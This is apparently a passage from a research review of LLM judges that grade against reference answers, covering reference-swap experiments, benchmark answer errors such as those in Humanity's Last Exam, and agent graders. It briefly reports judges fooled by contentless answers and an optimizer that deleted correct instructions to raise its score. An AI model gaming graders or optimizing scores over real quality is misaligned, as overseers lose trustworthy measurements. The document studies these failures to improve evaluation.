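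None of these figures isolates the effect of privileged information, because the better judge had both a checklist and the audited facts. A checklist could help by itself, because it makes the judge look for evidence of each requirement before reaching a verdict. The paper's account of the method also describes the direct judge as seeing only the end state, while its results section describes it as receiving the trajectory. If the first description is right, the direct judge also had much less evidence.

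Running the same checklist judge on the same trajectories with and without the paragraph of facts would isolate the effect of the facts. The published checklists would suit this test because their items mostly leave out the expected values. Until someone runs it, the 11.7-point difference can only be attributed to the checklist and the facts together, and possibly to the extra screenshots too.

### Questions with one right answer

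*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) isolates the effect of the reference answer on grading short answers to written questions. It has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect answer written by a language model. At least two people checked every label. Twelve models judged all 2,000 answers, once with the reference answer in the prompt and once without it. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

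| Judge | Without reference | With reference | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 93.8% | +13.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% | +16.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% | +17.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0% | 83.3% | +8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.4% | 61.0% | +5.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5% | 44.2% | −0.4 |

The reference raised accuracy by an average of 12.9 points across the twelve judges. Qwen3-32B's error rate fell from 21.1% to 4.2%. Qwen3-4B with a reference was more accurate than Qwen3-235B without one, even though the larger model has almost 60 times as many parameters.

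*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a similar pattern when judges are given a source document instead of an answer key. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, checked claims with and without the source text. The worst judge with the text reached a balanced accuracy of 0.775, while the best without it reached 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. As with answer keys, a cheap judge with the right information did better than an expensive one without it.

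The smallest Llama model gained nothing from the reference. It did worse than chance both with and without it, presumably because it couldn't follow the instructions well enough to compare two answers. A judge that has the reference doesn't need to solve the task, but it still has to be able to compare answers.

Even good judges can find it hard to compare an answer with the reference. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a correct list of values because its order differed from the reference, or a correct formula because it was not fully simplified. With the reference, Qwen3-32B judged 97.6% of numerical answers correctly but only 87.5% of equations. A task like SkyHigh, where the answer is one whole number, is close to the easiest case. A widely used program for checking mathematical answers was less accurate than the models, judging 85.6% of numerical answers correctly but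 only 51.6% of those written as text.

The remaining errors are more visible in a harder set of 1,000 answers, which Yan and colleagues selected because five strong judges had split three to two over them. Even with the reference, Qwen3-32B graded only 71.8% correctly, and the best judges 87.9%. Since 709 of the answers are wrong, a grader that marked every answer wrong would have scored 70.9%. Qwen3-32B was one of the five judges used to select the set, so its score is bound to be low. Still, for many judges, the reference doesn't resolve the disputed cases in which a benchmark designer might hope it would.

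### Can the judge answer the question itself?

If references work by sparing the judge from solving the problem, they should help most on questions the judge can't answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, which took about an hour each, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or unsure. Five of the models then served as judges, so the researchers already knew which questions each judge could solve.

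The table shows agreement with the human verdicts when a judge marked one response at a time. It uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
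| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Correct | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrect | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly. A human reference raised their agreement by more than 0.5 in all three cases. The margins of error are as large as ±0.14, but the gains are far larger.

References also helped on questions the judges could answer themselves, by 0.12 to 0.19. The simple account, in which a judge solves the problem and compares answers, doesn't predict this, because a judge that can find the right answer shouldn't need to be given it. This is probably because a judge that can solve a problem doesn't always do so while grading someone else's solution.

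The judge's own answer was not a reliable substitute for a human-written reference. MT-Bench used GPT-4 as the judge and gave it its own answers as references for the mathematics questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They rewrote the references before using the questions.

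But a reference doesn't have to come from a person. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, human references gave an average kappa of 0.69 across the five judges, and GPT-4o's own correct answers gave 0.61. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. The margins of error on the first two figures overlap, so correctness matters more than who wrote the reference. This is encouraging for systems like Gym-Anything, where scripts and models supply the expected values, as long as the audit works. Having a person check a reference costs much less than having them write one.

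### Pictures and olympiad problems

Zhou and colleagues studied a wider range of privileged information, using models from 2024 as graders. Their largest experiment was on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts. Guidelines raised accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 82.1% to 88.0% for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Accuracy rose more on a category of deliberately difficult conversations, by 9 points for Pro and 14 for Flash.

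For each of ten subsets of the prompts, Gemini Pro derived the guideline from 20 responses that people had already rated, so the grader had some indirect information about how people judged responses in the benchmark. The result shows that a grader can learn the preferences of a particular group of raters, which is useful but different from checking a fact.

Their experiment on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, tests each type of information separately. The graders compared answers from two models, and the researchers measured how well the graders' ratings correlated with the average human rating.

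| Information given to the grader | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Rating guideline | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Image description | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reference answer | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Most of the improvement came from the reference answer. A general guideline to reward correct and concise answers added almost nothing by itself, but it helped more when the grader also had the reference, presumably because the grader could then tell which answers were correct. With all three kinds of information, both models agreed with the average human rating more closely than individual raters did. But the people whose ratings were averaged had also seen the reference answers, so some of the improvement may come from giving the models the same answers those people had used.

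The third experiment used olympiad-level problems from the MathOdyssey dataset. GPT-4 Turbo had solved only about 10% of them, so counting correct answers was not a very informative way to compare models. Human experts instead compared 136 pairs of solutions, some written by models that had received hints, and the graders did the same with and without the worked solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best grader with the worked solution, with a correlation of 0.71 with the experts. It also had the largest gain, 0.37, so its correlation without the solution was about 0.34.

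A simple program that checked only the final answers reached a correlation of 0.60, much better than Claude did without the solution. The program preferred the attempt with the right answer and declared a tie if both were right or both were wrong. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing the answer, with a smaller gain from using a model that can also judge the quality of two failed attempts. With 136 pairs, a correlation of 0.71 has a margin of about 0.1 either way, so the advantage over the simple program is uncertain. For tasks with an exact answer, this is a reason to try code first.

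Zhou and colleagues also tested whether privileged information reduced known biases. For each bias, they calculated the share of the grader's errors that the bias alone would have produced. With privileged information, this share fell from 73.3% to 63.6% for the preference for longer answers and from 20.0% to 9.1% for the preference for formatted text, but rose from 43.3% to 45.5% for the grader's preference for its own answers.

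This last figure is a share of the remaining errors. The grader made fewer errors overall, so the figure doesn't mean that it favoured itself as often as before. The percentages would fit totals of 30 errors without the information and 11 with it, in which case errors that favoured the grader's own answers fell from 13 to 5. Krumdick and colleagues counted errors directly and found that a human reference reduced both the overall error rates and the gap between how judges treated their own answers and other models' answers. These results suggest that a reference makes self-preference less harmful but doesn't remove it, so using a different model as the judge is still a sensible precaution.

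### Does a reference help when many answers are acceptable?

More recent work suggests that adding a reference to the prompt is not enough for open-ended requests. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote the references for most of the experiments.

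With an ordinary prompt and no reference, average accuracy was 72.3%. It rose to 74.0% when the prompt included GPT-4o's response as a reference with little guidance on how to use it, and to 79.1% when the prompt told the judge to check facts and figures against the reference and penalise extra material. Some of that improvement came from better general instructions, since the researchers' own prompt reached 73.7% without a reference. The other 5.4 points came from the reference and the instructions for using it.

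Gym-Anything's scoring prompt has no such instructions. The loss may be small, because an exact number needs less explanation than a model response to an open-ended request, but adding a sentence of instructions takes almost no effort.

Weak judges gained the most. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% with the ordinary prompt to 77.5% with the reference, although the improved prompt alone raised it to 72.3%. Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.2% to 85.9%, and one mid-sized model did slightly worse with the reference than with the best prompt without one. The judges also agreed with each other in 81.4% of cases, up from 76.6%. The stronger judges were close to GPT-4o in ability, so its responses probably added little that they couldn't work out themselves. When people edited the references, even the strongest judges improved.

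These gains are much smaller than those in *VerifyBench*, which is to be expected because a reference for an open-ended request is only one of many good responses. A judge that treats it as the only one will fail some good alternatives.

### Working without a key, and training on the results

Some tasks have no expected value that somebody can extract from a script, so a substitute that is easier to obtain would be useful. The easiest is the judge's own answer. In the tests by Shi, Liu and colleagues, it gave an average accuracy of 73.3%, one point better than the ordinary prompt. Together with the results on finance questions, this suggests that a judge gains little from its own answer unless that answer is right. An answer from a stronger model works better, but the strongest available agents, for which the need is greatest, have no stronger model to grade them. The rubrics for software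 repairs described earlier are another partial substitute, but they also depend on a strong author.

The choice matters more when developers use the grades for training. A false pass in a benchmark only inflates the score, but in reinforcement learning it rewards the model's mistake, so the model may learn to repeat it.

Shi, Liu and colleagues trained two small models on their own preferences as judges. One version of each model judged with references and the other without. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a strong model compares responses with GPT-4's, references raised the score of Llama-3-8B from 67.5 to 73.1 and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 65.1 to 70.0. On a second test, Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.9 and 2.3 points. Both versions had already trained on the reference responses, so the difference comes from using the references again for judging. The benefit was substantial for coding and mathematics,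 where a reference can show that a response is wrong. For one model, it was smaller on creative tasks. Since model judges also produced the final scores, some of the gain could reflect a style that such judges rate highly.

The choice of judge still matters when the judge has the reference answer. Yan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems, varying only the judge that compared each attempt with the reference answer. Judges that did well on *VerifyBench*, such as Qwen3-4B, led to clear improvements on separate mathematics tests. Training with the weakest judges could leave the model worse at mathematics than before.

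## Does the grader follow the answer it is given?

A model judge can have the expected answer in its prompt and still grade by what it learned in training. In an example from *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), the question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the researchers had changed the reference answer from Shere Khan to Bing Russell. The answer being graded also named Bing Russell, but GPT-4o failed it, writing that the reference was incorrect, that the answer repeated the error, and that the enemy should be Shere Khan.

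A reference answer saves the judge from solving the task only if the judge grades against it. How often judges do this depends on the model, the instructions and the model's prior knowledge of the subject.

### Swapping the reference

Lee and colleagues took about 3,450 questions from four public datasets. Each question had its original reference and a wrong one. A language model wrote an answer in full sentences to match each reference, giving four combinations of reference and answer per question. A judge that follows the reference passes the two matching combinations and fails the other two, even when the reference is wrong.

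Let ACCᵒ be the judge's accuracy with the original references and ACCˢ its accuracy with the swapped ones. The reference-polarity accuracy gap is

RPAG = ACCᵒ − ACCˢ

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. A judge that ignores the reference and always grades correctly against the true answer would score 100% with the original references and 0% with the swapped ones, a gap of 100 points.

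The researchers made the wrong references in two main ways. A random swap replaced the correct answer with another of the same type from the same dataset, so the reference answer for the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup became Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, and the researchers kept it only if none of their thirteen judges marked it correct.

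The table gives the gap in percentage points for six of the judges. NQ-Open has general-knowledge questions, SciQ has science questions, PopQA has mostly "who" questions, and FreshQA has questions about facts that change at different speeds.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | FreshQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 | 13.2 |
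| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 24.8 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

The gaps are largest on science questions, where the facts are stable and the models have learned them well. They are smaller on PopQA, probably because a wrong name still makes sense as the answer to a "who" question. Plausible swaps cause much less trouble than random ones, and they better resemble the errors in real benchmarks, which are unlikely to list Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy.

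Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem affects all the judges and doesn't go away with greater capacity. That seems fair for size within a model family. On NQ-Open, for example, Qwen-2.5-32B has a larger gap than Qwen-2.5-7B (30.4 against 23.7). But it doesn't fit GPT-5, which never loses more than 2.8 points. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help, judging by the two versions of Qwen-3-30B, although the small Qwen-3-4B-think still has a gap of 40.0 on random science swaps.

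### Which way the errors go

With random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It scored near chance because it failed most answers, not because it was guessing. It correctly failed 85.5% of the answers that contradicted the swapped reference, but passed only 14.0% of those that matched it.

Qwen-3-4B-think made the opposite error. It passed 92.7% of the matching answers but failed only 24.0% of the true answers that contradicted the reference, so it usually passed both. GPT-5's few mistakes also tended to be passing true answers that contradicted the reference.

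Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks have references that conflict with the judge's knowledge. A judge that failed 86% of the matching answers on those tasks, as GPT-4o did, would lower a flawless agent's score by 4.3 points. At GPT-4o's failure rate for plausible science swaps, the loss would be about 2 points. A judge that accepts either answer wouldn't penalise the flawless agent, but it would also pass an agent that answered from memory without opening the file.

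### Is the judge's own knowledge the cause?

Lee and colleagues tested this with a control. They asked each judge the questions without a reference, selected the questions where its answer differed from the original reference, and used the judge's own answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap almost disappeared. The judges could evidently compare answers with a swapped reference when it matched their own answer.

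The control is imperfect because the original reference disagrees with the judge on these questions. A judge that always graded by its own knowledge should therefore have done badly with the original references, but the judges did not, probably because the disagreements were mild. For example, one question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The original reference is "separationism" and GPT-4o answered "secularism", and a judge may well accept either. So judges don't override every reference that differs from their own answer, and the strength of their knowledge probably matters more than whether the two answers differ.

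Two other results support this reading. Swapping in a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson as the star of *The Elephant Man*, produced larger gaps than swapping in an obscure one, because the judge has enough information about Johnson from training to rule him out. On FreshQA, the gaps were small for facts that change quickly, for which a model's training is unreliable.

### What better instructions achieve

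The main experiments used OpenAI's widely used grading template for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The template has no instructions for cases where the reference conflicts with the judge's knowledge. Some of the gap could come from this omission, so Lee and colleagues tried several alternative instructions with GPT-4o.

| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | PopQA, random | SciQ, plausible |
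|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 22.0 |
| Explicit rule to use only the reference | 22.5 | 34.1 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 49.2 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 40.3 | 66.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning, with a majority vote | 42.7 | 65.4 | 16.7 | 11.8 |

The explicit rule is a warning that the reference may differ from the judge's knowledge, with an instruction not to override it. It helped on every dataset, but most of the gap remained. Asking the judge for reasoning improved its grading of plausible swaps but made its grading of random science swaps much worse. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 the judge had explicitly put its own knowledge above the reference.

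Some current prompts include a rule of this kind. The prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) asks whether the answer is equivalent to the reference and adds, "Do not rely on external knowledge." One of Shi, Liu and colleagues' prompts for open-ended requests goes further and asks only which of two responses is more similar to the reference, so the judge does not need to consider what is true. They did not test this prompt with references that contradict the judge, so it may not close the gap either.

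The wording of such rules can have side effects. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested models that answer questions from a supplied passage, not judges. When o4-mini was given a false passage and told to resolve conflicts with the answer it believed correct, it adopted the false answer on 33.9% of questions about older events. When it was told to check the passage's reliability and then answer from it or decline, it adopted the false answer on 87.0%. With true passages, the second prompt lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. If judges behave similarly, a grading prompt should tell the judge to treat the reference as final, without also asking it to assess whether the reference is reliable.

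Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where the right verdict contradicts what the model knows. They have not tried it.

### Newer models and ordinary use

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found the same fault on a small scale in *Task Matters*. They compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on 50 free-text answers, some of them based on passages that contradicted what models had learned in training. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the human raters was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the human raters. One question asked whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being graded agreed, but also repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o failed it as dangerous, which is a sensible reaction to the advice, but its task was to check the answer against the reference.

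A revised version of the paper adds GPT-5.2, whose score fell more than any other model's when a passage conflicted with what it knew. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge and 33.7% with a plausible passage that contradicted it. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may therefore be more biased as judges.

This doesn't follow from that result. GPT-5.2 lost accuracy because it relied too much on the text in its prompt, whereas a judge that overrides a reference relies on it too little. In a more relevant result of theirs, GPT-5.2 was told to use only the passage and scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one it agreed with. But it was answering questions, not grading them. GPT-5's performance barely dropped when Lee and colleagues tested it as a judge. Neither group tested a judge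 newer than GPT-5, and for now the direct evidence favours the stronger models.

It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary grading, because most references are right and most judges agree with them. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini-2.5-Flash. One was wrong because the judge had ignored the reference. The question was ambiguous, and the answer was correct on a different reading. With only 30 verdicts, the true rate of such errors could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

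*Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of agents' memory for long conversations, describes a judge that passed an answer two human raters had failed. The answer placed an event on a Saturday, which the dialogue supported, but the reference gave an inconsistent weekday. The judge was probably right, which raises the separate problem of what a grader should do when the reference is faulty.

A judge can also fail to compare a response with the expected answer even when that answer doesn't conflict with the judge's own. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some reference-based judges accepted answers with no content, though judges retrained against such answers resist them.

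### An illustration: the altered tax rate

In an invented example, a benchmark includes an accounting program with the books of a fictional British company. The task's builder has set the sales tax in these books to 15% instead of the real standard rate of 20%, so that an agent has to read the settings. A customer has one unpaid invoice for £1,000 before tax, and the agent must report the customer's balance. The judge's note gives the expected value as £1,150.

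One agent opens the settings, finds the 15% rate and reports £1,150. The judge treats the note as mistaken because the British rate is 20%, and fails the agent for not reporting £1,200. Another agent assumes 20% without opening the settings, reports £1,200 and passes. Both verdicts are wrong because the judge replaced the answer in the note with its own.

The conflict comes from general knowledge used to calculate the company's balance, since the judge could not have learned the balance itself in training. The builder could reduce the risk by adding to the note that the 15% rate is deliberate and that £1,200 is the answer of an agent that did not check. The note would then mark the familiar value as a distractor and alert the judge to the conflict.

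### Do invented values cause less conflict?

Graders probably do follow the answer they are given. No model can have learned the total flight time of SkyHigh Surveyors in training, for example, so a grader has no prior knowledge that conflicts with the expected answer of 135 minutes. It could still add up the flights in the screenshots and get a different total, but that would be a calculation error rather than a conflict with its prior knowledge.

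*FutureBench* shows the same effect in models that answer questions. GPT-5.1 was told to prefer the answer it believed correct, but it still adopted the false answer from a passage 42.7% of the time for events before its training data ended and 92.0% of the time for later events.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test with agents. The judges in the study decide whether each value in an agent's tool call is right. A tool call is a request to another program, and its values might include a date or a vehicle ID. In references that named the correct value, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks with errors from real models, the four judges' acceptance rates fell by 15 to 57 percentage points for correct values and rose by 20 to 58 points for wrong ones.

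The effect was weaker on a third benchmark, where the researchers used a rule to generate the wrong values. One judge, Jev, had an acceptance rate for correct values that fell by only 3 points there. The four judges were two specialised scoring models and two open models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest general models. Ma and colleagues also didn't compare familiar values with unfamiliar ones. Their result is what one would expect if judges defer to a reference on unfamiliar material, but their experiments differ from the question-answering experiments in much more than familiarity.

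*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) does make that comparison, for a different kind of grading. Language models turned short records about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences, and a judge, Kimi K3, scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to its record. Some records were true, some used invented names, and some had real names or dates in the wrong places. People also scored 648 of the sentences.

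| Type of record | Kimi K3's average score minus the human score |
|---|---|
| True | +0.35 |
| Invented | +0.25 |
| Altered | +0.16 |

Kimi K3 scored sentences higher than people did throughout, but the gap was smaller when the record was false. Relative to sentences from true records, it marked down those from invented records by 0.10 points and those from altered records by 0.19. Both effects are small, and their order is as expected. The model does not appear to have marked sentences down because it recognised the record as altered, since it labelled many of the true ones as altered when the researchers asked it to classify them.

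Telling the judge which records were false did not reliably fix the problem. It made little difference to Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a weaker judge, became more lenient, and its agreement with people fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.50.

Nobody appears to have measured this effect in judges that grade complete agent runs. Gym-Anything would suit such a test because its tasks include both invented flight records and published measurements of a real planet. Researchers could alter the expected values in both kinds of task, give the judge runs that match the altered values, and compare how often it fails the runs of each kind.

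## What happens when the reference is wrong or too narrow?

A judge that always grades against the reference will repeat any mistakes in it. The reference may be false, it may be only one of several valid answers, or it may be so brief that correct extra detail looks like an error. These faults distort scores in different ways and need different fixes.

### What each fault does to a score

Suppose the judge's note for the SkyHigh task omitted the 5 October flight and gave a total of 90 minutes instead of 135. The judge would fail every agent that found both flights and pass any agent that missed the same one. A wrong reference therefore causes both false fails and false passes. As with distractors, false passes are most likely when many readers would make the same mistake.

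A narrow reference mostly causes false fails. If an agent has to book a meeting and two time slots suit everyone, a grader whose reference lists only one of them fails every agent that picks the other. The narrow reference doesn't cause the grader to pass agents that choose an unsuitable slot.

A reference that is too brief also tends to cause false fails, because nothing in it supports the extra detail in a correct answer. Telling the judge to ignore extra detail would prevent some of these, but it would also let wrong details pass.

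Developers often run each task several times and average the results. This reduces random variation, but a faulty reference is the same in every run. Let f be the share of tasks with a false reference, a the agent's true success rate, and q the chance that the agent gives the false expected answer. If the false references are spread evenly over easy and hard tasks, the measured rate settles at

m = (1 − f)a + f·q

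so the error is f(q − a), however many runs there are. With f = 10%, a = 80% and q = 5%, the agent scores 72.5%, and a thousand runs only make that figure more precise.

Taking the majority of several votes from the judge can increase its error rate. If a judge fails a correct but unusually detailed answer 70% of the time, a majority of five independent votes fails it 84% of the time.

### False answers in Humanity's Last Exam

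The best-documented case is *Humanity's Last Exam*, a question-answering benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects, each with a reference answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) rejected submitted questions that leading models had already answered correctly. This kept the benchmark hard, but it also favoured questions whose reference answers were wrong.

Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and the models solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes the 760 sound questions that the models solve and keeps 190. It also keeps nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that solves the problem gives an answer that doesn't match the reference. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

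Human review was not thorough enough to offset this. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, used human reviewers and AI to compare the chemistry and biology answers with published research. It judged about 29% of them wrong or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set. The benchmark's makers then ran their own checks and estimated 18%.

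Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole benchmark in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts separately assessed each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the reference. Internal experts then decided whether to keep the question unchanged. If it was faulty but repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose one or combined them.

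The reviewers accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, so these figures don't show that nearly three quarters of the answers were wrong.

One false reference answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when the same model does both jobs. The reference answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips introduce tiny numerical differences. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a grader relying on the reference would have failed a model that understood the method.

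The table shows accuracy on the text-only questions for four of the models tested. The last two columns cover only questions where the audit changed the question or the answer.

| Model | All, original | All, after audit | Changed, original | Changed, after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
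| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

Each figure averages five attempts per question, so random variation explains little of the change. Dividing the gain on all questions by the gain on the changed ones suggests that the audit changed the question or answer in roughly a quarter of cases. This share is close to FutureHouse's figure for chemistry and biology, but the share includes faulty questions as well as faulty answers.

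The errors also affected models unequally. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 was 4.6 points behind Gemini 3 Pro before the audit and 3.5 points ahead afterwards. Gemini stayed ahead over the whole benchmark, but its lead shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. Models' answers were used as part of the evidence to find and fix faults, so the corrected references may favour answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this problem but doesn't rule it out.

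### False references for agents

In agent benchmarks, a reference that was once correct can also stop working. By mid-2025, changes to live websites had broken some of the scripts that OSWorld used to inspect pages, so it underestimated agents' performance on its Chrome tasks by 28%.

Shi and colleagues examined tasks from a newer version, OSWorld 2.0. In one, the agent reads emails, finds an approval letter among decoys and compiles a checklist across ten files. The grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0 while two weaker ones scored 1. The leading model may have made a mistake, but the task involves dozens of steps, and a single score can't show whether the agent or the reference was at fault. They also mention incorrect reference files that caused correct work to fail, but don't report how common these files were.

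A false label does more damage when another system acts on it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running optimizers on agents that reviewed contracts. An optimizer is a model that repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its score. A program converted human reviewers' comments into reference labels, but it marked a clause as compliant whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record.

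One agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the program labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and failed the agent. The optimizer then treated the correct report as an error and deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, and the agent's score rose even though its work got worse. Repeating the tests would not have exposed the mistake, since the result for an unchanged set usually moved by at most one case between runs.

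Wahi also relies on model-generated references. In one test, a judge rates the code in 54 software directories on a five-point scale. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. A strong model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, labeled the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this puts a model in the position the paper argues against, and explains that the alternative was to have no benchmark.

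For those 39 directories, agreement with the reference means agreement between two models, which may make the same mistake. In the paper, a judge prompt tuned on 15 directories matched their labels exactly 80% of the time, but only 51.9% across all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but if those 15 were the ones the engineers had scored, some of the drop could come from the switch to model-written labels.

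### One good answer among many

Good work can also fail when the reference is correct. In another of Wahi's tests, the agent had to quote the part of a contract that broke a rule. A script counted the distinct words that the quotation and the reference shared, divided that by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and required a score of at least 0.5. An agent that quoted only the 15 words that mattered from a 40-word reference would score about 0.38 and fail. Human readers considered such shortened quotations correct.

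*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by three researchers at the company Hosho, tests what happens when the grader is a model. In the main experiments, which used seven public datasets, the researchers kept the judge and the scoring fixed and varied only the information they gave the judge. In one condition, they gave it the output, sometimes with the question. In the other, they also gave it the material that the output had to respect.

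| Dataset | Work to be judged | Material it had to respect |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and descriptions of data | Retrieved passages |
| WMT-MQM | Translations | Original sentence |
| FRANK | News summaries | News article |
| IFEval | Responses with checkable requirements | Instruction |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue and summaries | Supporting facts |
| LLM-AggreFact | Factual claims | Source document |
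| GSM8K | Solutions to arithmetic problems | Problem statement |

The experiment with reference summaries used FRANK, a dataset in which people labelled 632 summary sentences as correct or erroneous. Each article also came with a human-written summary. Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for errors under four conditions. Precision is the share of the errors it reported that were real.

| Shown besides the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
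|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge the article raised its precision by 0.195. Adding the reference summary then lowered precision by 0.160, reversing 82% of the gain. The judge found 93% of the real errors with both documents and 84% with the article alone, but only because it flagged far more sentences of every kind when it had both.

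The likely cause is that two good summaries of the same article include different facts. If a sentence reports a fact that is in the article but not in the reference summary, the judge flags it as unsupported. The researchers suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article. They measured only the judge's verdicts, so they present this as an interpretation.

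References had the opposite effect on questions with one right answer. On 500 pairs of correct and incorrect answers from HaluEval, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it saw only the question and the answer being graded, 0.852 when it also saw the supporting facts, and 0.919 when it saw the reference answer instead of the facts. With both, it was about 0.903. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer largely repeats the reference and is easy to pass. The reference helped less with wrong answers, of which the judge caught 88.2%, compared with 85.0% using the facts.

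The SkyHigh total is like the HaluEval answers because the flight records allow only one number. A report on those flights would be more like a news summary, and giving the judge a reference report could lead it to reject details that the records support.

The FRANK result doesn't necessarily contradict the gains that references brought on open-ended requests, described earlier. Those judges had to choose the better of two responses, with detailed instructions on using the reference, whereas Hosho's judge had to find errors in individual sentences. A reference summary can show which of two summaries is better even if it doesn't contain evidence for every sentence in them.

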